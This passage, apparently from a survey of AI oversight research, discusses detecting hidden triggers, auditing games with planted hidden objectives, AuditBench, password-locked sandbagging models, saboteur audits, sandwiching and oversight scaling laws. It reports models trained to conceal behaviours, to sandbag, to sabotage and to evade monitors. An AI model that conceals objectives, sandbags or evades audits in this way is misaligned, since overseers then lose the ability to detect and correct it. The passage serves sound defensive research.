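The ranking is now reversed, with importance sampling last. For the rarest outputs it often found no input and returned zero. An overseer looking for a hidden trigger would also start without a known failing input, so this comparison seems more relevant than the earlier one. The losses in the table aren't on the same scale as Wu and Hilton's.

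The new method's lead over recombined activations is less secure. At α = 2, recombination did much better, with average losses of 8, 2,017 and 857, compared with 670, about 20,500 and 4,547 for the new method. Recombination tends to overestimate, which helps when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Overestimating might be the better error for an overseer trying to prevent a catastrophe, though it would also lead developers to reject more safe models. The staged search takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination.

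The ground-truth probabilities are also unreliable for the rarest outputs, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the outputs with the fewest hits, the staged search no longer beat recombination across the whole range of outputs at α = 1.5, though it still did better on the rarer of the remaining outputs.

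Like latent adversarial training, the staged search can end up in states that no text produces. Keeping its steps close to the distribution of ordinary activations reduces this risk, but the results depend heavily on how well the search models that distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 outputs on one difficult type of input. When they modeled the distribution as a bell curve, 11 estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with one when they used their usual heavier-tailed curve. A trigger's internal signal could be much further from ordinary activations than anything in this test, and they don't treat their estimates as safety guarantees.

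A more direct approach would calculate the probability of failure from the weights, without samples. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Wilson Wu, Hilton, Christiano and others that does this for wide networks with random weights and can beat sampling even on rare events. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, including any trigger, so extending the method to them remains the hard part.

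### Forecasting from near misses

A model's answers to the same prompt usually vary, so a prompt that looks harmless in one test may still have a small chance of producing a bad answer. That chance can act as an early warning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

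Let Q(*N*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *N* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(*N*) often falls as a power of *N*, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time *N* grows tenfold. Suppose the value is 20 for the top prompt in a hundred and 10 for the top prompt in a thousand. If it keeps halving, it will be 5 at 10,000 prompts and 2.5 at 100,000:

| Prompts | −ln Q | Chance of a bad answer from the top prompt |
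|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A tester who tried each of the first thousand prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it.

They tested the forecasts on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, against about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

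Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single model run. A smaller test counted any answer that contained the key information, and the forecasts were still accurate. The researchers also varied the instructions given to an AI assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the test used multiple-choice questions, so the results may be a poor guide to what a model would do as an agent.

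The forecasts can help developers who have tested a thousand prompts and expect a hundred thousand similar ones in deployment. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. That assumption fails if a user adapts to the model's answers or if the model detects that it is deployed.

The method also assumes that prompts that almost cause a failure provide information about those that do, but an exact trigger may have no near misses. A model that compares the full product of two numbers with RSA-2048 could have a negligible elicitation probability for every wrong pair and a probability of 1 for the right pair. The ten highest values in a test would then come from unrelated weaknesses, and extrapolating from them would forecast those weaknesses instead. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking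 the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a running measure of danger. This could give warning if the probability rises gradually before a failure, but for this trigger it could stay flat until someone published the factors.

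## Testing overseers on models with planted failures

When an overseer finds nothing wrong with a model, people need to know how often that overseer misses failures. Testers can estimate this by planting failures in models and counting how many the overseer finds.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, a red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a blue team tries to find it. The red team knows which behaviour it planted, so it can score the blue team's report. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes these games as a way to check whether an audit catches everything it should.

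The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers first trained the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

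Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Access to the training data helped a great deal because a search could turn up the invented documents. An accidental failure may leave no document that describes it.

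People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. An agent that Anthropic built in 2025 won the same game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and its success rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be lower on other models.

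### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 56 target models instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, planted each in two ways, and used two methods to train the resulting models not to confess. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in the right context.

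The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the assistant behaves this way. Many models then confessed when asked. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate at about 9 per cent for the models trained on conversations and 51 per cent for those trained on documents. The stronger form of concealment training, which penalises confessions directly, cut these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent.

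The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then names ten possible hidden behaviours. It succeeds if an AI grader decides that any of the ten matches the real one. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
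| Target continues raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer begun for it, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Target's internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The tools take the target out of its usual role, in which it has learned not to disclose its planted behaviour, and they don't examine its internals. For example, the investigator rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers through ordinary chat. When the investigator had the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the target treated such people, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one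 model and 14 of 16 on another.

Like the scanner that recovers memorised triggers, this relies on the target repeating part of its training data, so it wouldn't help with the RSA-2048 trigger.

The success rate also varied widely between planting methods. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall average of 58.0 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. Asking a model to continue raw text presumably works best when it learned the behaviour from raw text.

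Interpretability tools helped less. The five tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity directly into words, were of little use on any group.

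Some behaviours were exceptions. In one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, an AI model trained to describe another model's internal activity.

### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether a tool's output alone was enough to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test helped the investigator little. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

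Part of the explanation is that the investigator often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used that option. When a second model wrote the prompts, the same technique became the most successful tool.

Tools can also distract investigators. Investigators that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as those with no extra tool, and many of their questions followed up on ideas from the reports. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to misbehaviour it didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

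Even with the right evidence, the investigator could reach the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

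An overseer could miss the RSA-2048 trigger in the same way. A tool might show that the model multiplies numbers and compares the product with a stored value, and the overseer might dismiss this as ordinary arithmetic. A test of an overseer therefore has to score its final answer, because an overseer with good tools can still reach the wrong one.

### Newer tools and stronger investigators

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report their own hidden behaviours. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these models describe what it has learned. AuditBench's standard investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0 per cent with an older tool, so the adapter's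 real lead may be smaller.

In another test, closer to hidden triggers, they trained nine models to comply with encrypted harmful requests. For seven of the nine, the adapter led at least once to the correct conclusion that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues suggest this is because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models hadn't learned to write. A similar report about the RSA-2048 trigger would warn developers that the model can turn on its users, which would give them a reason to hold it back. But the report wouldn't reveal when the model does this, so developers would have no pseudo-input.

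In May 2026, researchers repeated the 2025 game with a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, the investigator could discover the hidden objective without any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the investigator's success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times the baseline.

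This agent often found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately when it could search only the early training data, which contained them. It did worse when it could search all the training data, because it expected the problem to be in the later stages and looked mostly there.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are not the strongest models of late 2026, so today's best overseers may well do better than these scores suggest.

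### False alarms

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An investigator that must name ten suspicions would also name ten about a harmless model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in its game. The red team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on tests) unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

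After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. A developer could therefore remove the sandbagging without being able to tell which models had it. Taylor and colleagues point out that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

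### What a score supports

Suppose an overseer finds nine of ten planted failures. Its true success rate on failures of this kind, *p*, could be well below 90 per cent. A standard way to set a lower limit is to find the *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.61, so at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, finding nine out of ten supports only the claim that the true rate is at least about 61 per cent. To support a rate of at least 90 per cent, the overseer would have to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46.

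Repeating the test on the same models doesn't remove the uncertainty about new behaviours. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, which gives a precise average for its 56 models, but the runs cover only 14 behaviours in one base model. If an overseer found eight of 14 independently chosen behaviours, or 57 per cent, the lower confidence limit for the share of new behaviours it would find would be about 33 per cent.

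What a clean audit is worth also depends on how likely a failure was beforehand. Let *h* be that prior chance and *c* the share of failures the overseer catches. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has a hidden failure after a clean audit is

*h*(1 − *c*) / (*h*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *h*)

With a prior chance of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Share of failures the overseer catches | Chance of a hidden failure after a clean audit |
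|---|---|
| 31% | 7.1% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | 0.1% |

The 58 per cent is AuditBench's best score, used here only as an illustration. Its investigator gets ten guesses, which is an easier task than declaring a model safe or unsafe, and the score includes no harmless models. False alarms would make the audit less informative. If an overseer caught 58 per cent of failures but also flagged 20 per cent of harmless models, a clean audit would leave a 5.5 per cent chance of a failure, and only about a quarter of the flagged models would have a failure.

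The last row is for a developer who will tolerate a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. To show at 95 per cent confidence that an overseer catches 99.1 per cent of failures, testers would need to plant more than 330 different failures, and the overseer would have to find them all.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

These calculations depend on the planted failures being a fair sample of the failures an overseer will meet, but people can plant only the failures they can think of and train into a model. Failures that arise in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find, and there is evidence that the difference could be large.

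Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often across methods. Interpretability tools still found the quirks much more easily after some methods than others, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to the next.

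On average, activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained new models on the first models' answers to pass on the quirks. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the success rate fell to 16.3 per cent. In another variant, the researchers put the quirk in the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The success rate there was 10.8 per cent.

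The models had about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the figures may not hold for large models. But an overseer's score evidently depends on both the behaviour and the method used to plant it. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that enter earlier in training to be even harder to detect. Most of their best results also required comparing the model with a clean version, which developers may not have if the failure arose in the original training.

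An unrealistic test can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They took 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car, and planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Because an artificial test can make a tool's score too high or too low, testers can't correct for it just by subtracting a few points.

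Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to make a fair test, since an overseer that misses a behaviour the model hardly shows hasn't necessarily done badly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model.

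Deliberate planting can make a failure harder to find, too. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist the training that exposed the planted sandbaggers.

None of this evidence covers failures that testers couldn't plant because they didn't know they were possible, or the triggers that make relaxed adversarial training necessary. A person could type an input that sets off any of AuditBench's behaviours, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an overseer can describe inputs it can't produce.

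### Making the tests more convincing

The most straightforward remedy is to plant each behaviour in many ways and see whether an overseer's success carries over from one way to another. Shenoy and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence, since their adapter worked on AuditBench even though they had trained it on models built without other researchers' methods.

They also tested a case closer to a natural failure, where the hidden behaviour was in the base model before the adapter's training began, as a failure from ordinary training would be. In the usual set-up, they trained the adapter on a clean base model and added the behaviour later. For two behaviours, the adapted models described what they had learned in 22 and 26 per cent of answers in the usual set-up, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was there from the start. These lower rates were still well above the zero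 that the researchers got without the adapter.

Testers can also make planted failures harder to find than the ones they expect to meet. If an overseer can find what a red team has worked hard to hide, it should be able to find a similar failure that nobody has hidden. AuditBench's concealment training and the confusing habits in the sandbagging game both rely on this argument, which is reasonable as long as the planted failure is harder to find in the ways that matter. Concealment training stops a model from admitting to the planted behaviour, but it doesn't spread that behaviour through the whole network or give it a trigger that nobody can type.

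A trigger built from primes that only the testers know would fill that last gap. But success would still be evidence only about a kind of failure the testers had thought of.

Blind tests address a different problem, which is that people can adapt their methods to an answer they know. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

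On its own, the automated tester flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent to sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. This is another example of the tool-to-agent gap, which the human auditor closed by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores and finding the evidence there.

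Catching three out of three saboteurs shows only that the true detection rate is at least about 37 per cent, at the same confidence as before. With only two harmless models, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent. The saboteurs also did not try to hide from the audit. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise an audit might behave well throughout it, and leave that case to future work.

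Researchers can also try their tools on faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, the tool that translates internal activity into sentences showed that this activity focused heavily on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

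That is a confirmed explanation of a natural fault, which no planted failure can provide. But the odd behaviour was already visible before anyone looked inside the model. We also can't calculate a detection rate from successes like this, because nobody knows how many natural faults the same tools have missed.

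## Measuring whether an overseer is strong enough for a given model

An overseer that finds most planted failures in one model may miss them in a more capable one, so its detection rate means little unless we know which model it was measured on. An overseer is strong enough for a particular model if the chance of a hidden failure is acceptably small when it reports none, and if it doesn't achieve this by rejecting nearly everything. Whether an overseer meets this standard depends on the abilities of both, how much of the model the overseer may inspect, and how long it has. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually done, since a company may skip checks to save money or time.

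An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether it can catch a model's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote Python code. They readily found mistakes that made an automatic check fail, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident.

General ability is not a reliable guide either. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures how much AI supervisors improve other agents' results by stepping in during a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised results by 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, by 27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain was at least six points smaller than either. It wrote about 1,000 tokens at each checkpoint, while the two leaders wrote roughly 6,000 and 9,000. Most differences between pairs of supervisors were not statistically significant, but a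 developer who picked the most famous model could easily have picked a worse overseer.

### The limit set by the evidence

Some failures leave no sign in what the overseer sees, and then more ability doesn't help. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an exact limit for an overseer that reads one transcript and decides whether it came from a clean system or a faulty one. Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from the clean system and P₁ the distribution from the faulty one. Then

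balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty transcripts the overseer blocks and the share of clean ones it approves. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Xu tested this on an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes reveals one customer's data to another. If the leaked address looks like any other address, TV is 0 and any overseer can only guess. If the assistant gives a blood type as a delivery address, TV is 1 and a 20-line program catches every leak. Nine language models averaged only 60.9 per cent on those obvious leaks. In a related comparison, telling them to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. The models were old by late 2026 standards, with the newest from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation. Xu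 found no link between their general capability and their scores, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

If a model with the RSA-2048 trigger behaves exactly like a harmless one whenever the factors are absent, TV is 0 for the transcripts anyone can produce. An overseer that reads only transcripts will then be right half the time, no matter how intelligent it is. Its intelligence matters only when it also has other evidence, such as the model's weights.

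### Sandwiching

The oldest of the proposed measurements is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra described in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), using medical advice as an example. GPT-3 was trained on more text about illness than most people have read, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. People without medical training try to get good advice out of such a model, using whatever tools and methods they like, and doctors then judge the result. The model is "sandwiched" because it knows more than the first group and less than the second. The doctors must not take part in the training, because the experiment would then show only that experts can supervise a model.

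Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. With the assistant's help, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone. So people can sometimes get more from a model than it gives when simply asked, even though they can't simply trust its answers.

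A commenter on Cotra's post was less hopeful about the general problem, and compared the untrained group to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but relies on the lawyer's knowledge of the law. The commenter argued that although people have had centuries to improve this arrangement, an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a better contract.

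Sandwiching stops working when no expert is better than the model, because nobody can then mark the answers. Cotra's post mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that probably makes Go moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. People can still judge a strange Go move by the game's final score, but they have no such score for a model with a hidden trigger until the trigger appears.

Testers can partly avoid this by giving capable people too little time or hiding some relevant facts from them, as another commenter suggested, instead of looking for experts. Bowman and colleagues' time limit is an example. If facts are hidden, the "expert" can be anyone who has them. This matters for triggers because a tester can know a secret about a model without being more intelligent than it.

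### Flaws that a system recognises but doesn't report

An overseer may notice a problem and still leave it out of its report. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by comparing the same model's ability to generate an answer, recognise whether an answer is flawed, and explain the flaw in a critique.

To put all three on one scale, they used each ability to choose between answers:

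1. For generation, they measured the average quality of the model's answers.
2. For recognition, the model wrote two answers and gave each a private rating of how likely it was to contain a flaw. The researchers kept the one with the better rating and measured its quality.
3. For explanation, the model wrote a critique of each answer. People judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

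Suppose the answers chosen by private rating win 65 per cent of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, and those chosen by critique win 60 per cent. The five-point difference suggests that the ratings contain information the critiques leave out.

Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries of a text, where it was about as wide for their largest models as for smaller ones, and on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The difference was reversed on addition and a reading-comprehension exam. That can happen because people check the critiques, so the model gets credit for a lucky guess about a flaw. Despite the gap, people who had the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws.

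A gap doesn't prove that the model could explain the flaw. The model might have recognised the writing style of a contractor whose summaries were often poor, without knowing what was wrong with this one. An overseer could similarly distrust a model with the RSA-2048 trigger without being able to describe the trigger.

Finding no gap is even less informative. If an overseer is unaware of the trigger, its ratings and critiques will both miss it, and the two scores will show no gap. The method also needs someone who can tell good answers and valid critiques from bad ones. Saunders and colleagues relied on contractors, who made mistakes even on short texts.

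Newer studies mostly compare noticing an error with locating it, and the results vary by task. In *C2-Faith* (2026), AI judges looked for a faulty step in a chain of reasoning. All three judges noticed the fault in 79.8 per cent of cases, but they were worse at identifying the faulty step, even with a two-step margin of error. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges that flagged an error in an answer pointed to the right source passage at least 94 per cent of the time, but this figure excludes the errors they didn't flag.

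An overseer can also point to the right place without recognising the fault there. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the models picked out the sentence containing the error in 69 per cent of the faulty notes, against 12.6 per cent for random choice. But they often called both notes faulty, and in an average of 38 per cent of those cases they had pointed to the relevant sentence in both notes, even though it was correct in one. They may have learned which kind of sentence tends to contain errors without being able to recognise an error. Similarly, an overseer that always flags the arithmetic in a network would locate the RSA-2048 trigger, but it would also flag every harmless model that can multiply.

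A model that can do a task may still miss mistakes in it, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found for school mathematics. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble detecting missing steps than contradictions or invented facts. Prompting the models to look for omissions helped them catch more, but also led to more false alarms. An overseer's clean report is hard to review for the same reason. If the overseer has missed a trigger, the report may contain no false statement for a reviewer to catch.

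### Oversight as a contest

Chess players have ratings that predict who will win, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same system to overseers. If the overseer has rating E_O in some game and the model it oversees has rating E_M, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_M − E_O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. An overseer rated 400 points below the model wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

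These ratings, called Elo ratings, measure skill at one particular game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that a model below some level of general ability can't play the game at all, that above this level its skill rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and that beyond a certain point its skill stops rising. The slope of the line is how much skill at the game increases for a given increase in general ability, and it can differ between the two sides.

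They fitted such lines to four games:

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret killer among the players | Both sides, the villagers more |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side of a question | The judge, but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot harmful code hidden in a program | Both sides, the attacker more |
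| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | The monitor, but not the AI |

The results for debate and the wargame are encouraging because stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents didn't. In the code game, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the auditor than those of weaker attackers.

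Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of overseers could be used to oversee a much stronger model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if the oversight succeeds and then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

Splitting the gap in ability into a chain of smaller steps helps when the game already favours the overseer. Suppose first that the game favours neither side and that a point of general ability is worth one point in the game. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24 per cent of the time each, so both succeed only 5.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the gap in general ability is 800 points. A single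 step still succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, but four 200-point steps succeed about 76 per cent of the time each, and the whole chain succeeds about 33 per cent of the time.

With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
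| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would score 50 per cent. The chances of successful oversight fall further as the gap between overseer and model grows, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent. These success rates are all too low for a developer who would tolerate only a 0.1 per cent risk.

The estimates are rough because they extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, assume that the steps are independent, and rely on models that cheated because a prompt told them to. Votes on Chatbot Arena also partly measure how pleasant an answer is. The method will probably remain useful after these estimates are out of date, since anyone can fit new lines to new models and see whether overseers are getting stronger or weaker relative to the models they oversee.

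The code game has a more basic limit for hidden triggers. The attacker had to supply an input that set off the backdoor, so the game excluded every failure whose triggering input nobody can write.

An overseer that detects a problem is of little use if whoever receives its report can't act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated over a used car whose seller concealed a failing transmission. A small model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer. Buyers then walked away more often, but the weaker ones still frequently accepted a bad deal after the warning.

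### Checking by a model of the same size

Overseers needn't always be stronger than the model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how surprised it was, meaning how low a probability it gave to the words in that answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the score is

exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(token))

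where *p* is the probability that the second model gives each token after reading the question and the answer so far. A high score suggests a mistake. The second model doesn't have to write anything, and nobody has to know the right answer.

The test measured how often a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. More accurate checkers did no better on MMLU than less accurate ones. Some of the best results came from pairing models of equal size from different families, which made different mistakes because their training differed.

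On trivia questions, by contrast, the score averaged 0.78 when the checker was much more accurate than the first model and 0.59 when it was only slightly more accurate. Two models of similar ability may not know the same facts. On school mathematics, the method was weak, scoring about 0.62 with no clear trend. Having the checker solve the problem itself and compare the answers worked much better, scoring 0.90, but took more computation.

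"Equal size" slightly overstates how evenly matched the models were. In the best of the same-size pairs that the paper highlights, the checker got 72 per cent of the exam questions right and the model it checked got 56 per cent. Gorbett and Jana tested no pair in which the checker was less accurate than the model it checked, which is the case that matters most for overseeing models more capable than any available checker.

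The advantage of using an overseer from a different model family may also shrink, because an overseer is likely to miss errors it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Even with an ideal checker, the method would give no advance warning of the RSA-2048 trigger. The suspect model answers everyday questions normally, so the checker has nothing unusual to detect until someone supplies the factors.

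### Testing what people understand

Hubinger doubts that behavioural tests can ever settle whether a capable model is safe, because a deceptive model would try to pass them. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) instead proposes testing whether developers can show that they know what kind of model their training produced and why. Developers would have to show more understanding for more capable models.

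Hubinger found that it isn't enough to test whether developers can predict how their model will behave in new situations. Testers can't set up the case that matters because of what he calls "RSA-2048-style problems", so a developer might predict well on every case they can set up and still be wrong about that one. A developer could also predict well without understanding the model, by training a second, similar model and reporting what it does.

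He also found other candidates inadequate. Auditing games measure how good a set of tools is across many models, rather than how well anyone understands a particular one. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network's inner workings by checking whether the parts named in it are enough to account for a behaviour, so someone could pass by naming every part of the network.

In comments on the post, Hubinger suggested two stricter tests. One would require developers to explain exactly why each past failure occurred. The other would require them to remove a known failure only by taking examples out of the training data, which would show that they knew where it came from. Both tests need a failure that is already known, and the second would require expensive retraining. He also wanted any such test to cover the worst case, since understanding that holds only for typical inputs has the same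 weakness as ordinary testing. How to design a test that does this is still an open problem.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe a detailed procedure, though for a more modest purpose. They worry that nobody at the leading AI companies will understand the companies' code, most of which AI now writes. They found signs of this in open-source AI projects, where by June 2026 human reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per line on code with detectable AI use as reviewers had written on code in early 2024.

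In a comprehension audit, independent auditors with access to a company's internal systems choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer the auditors' questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what they did and why.

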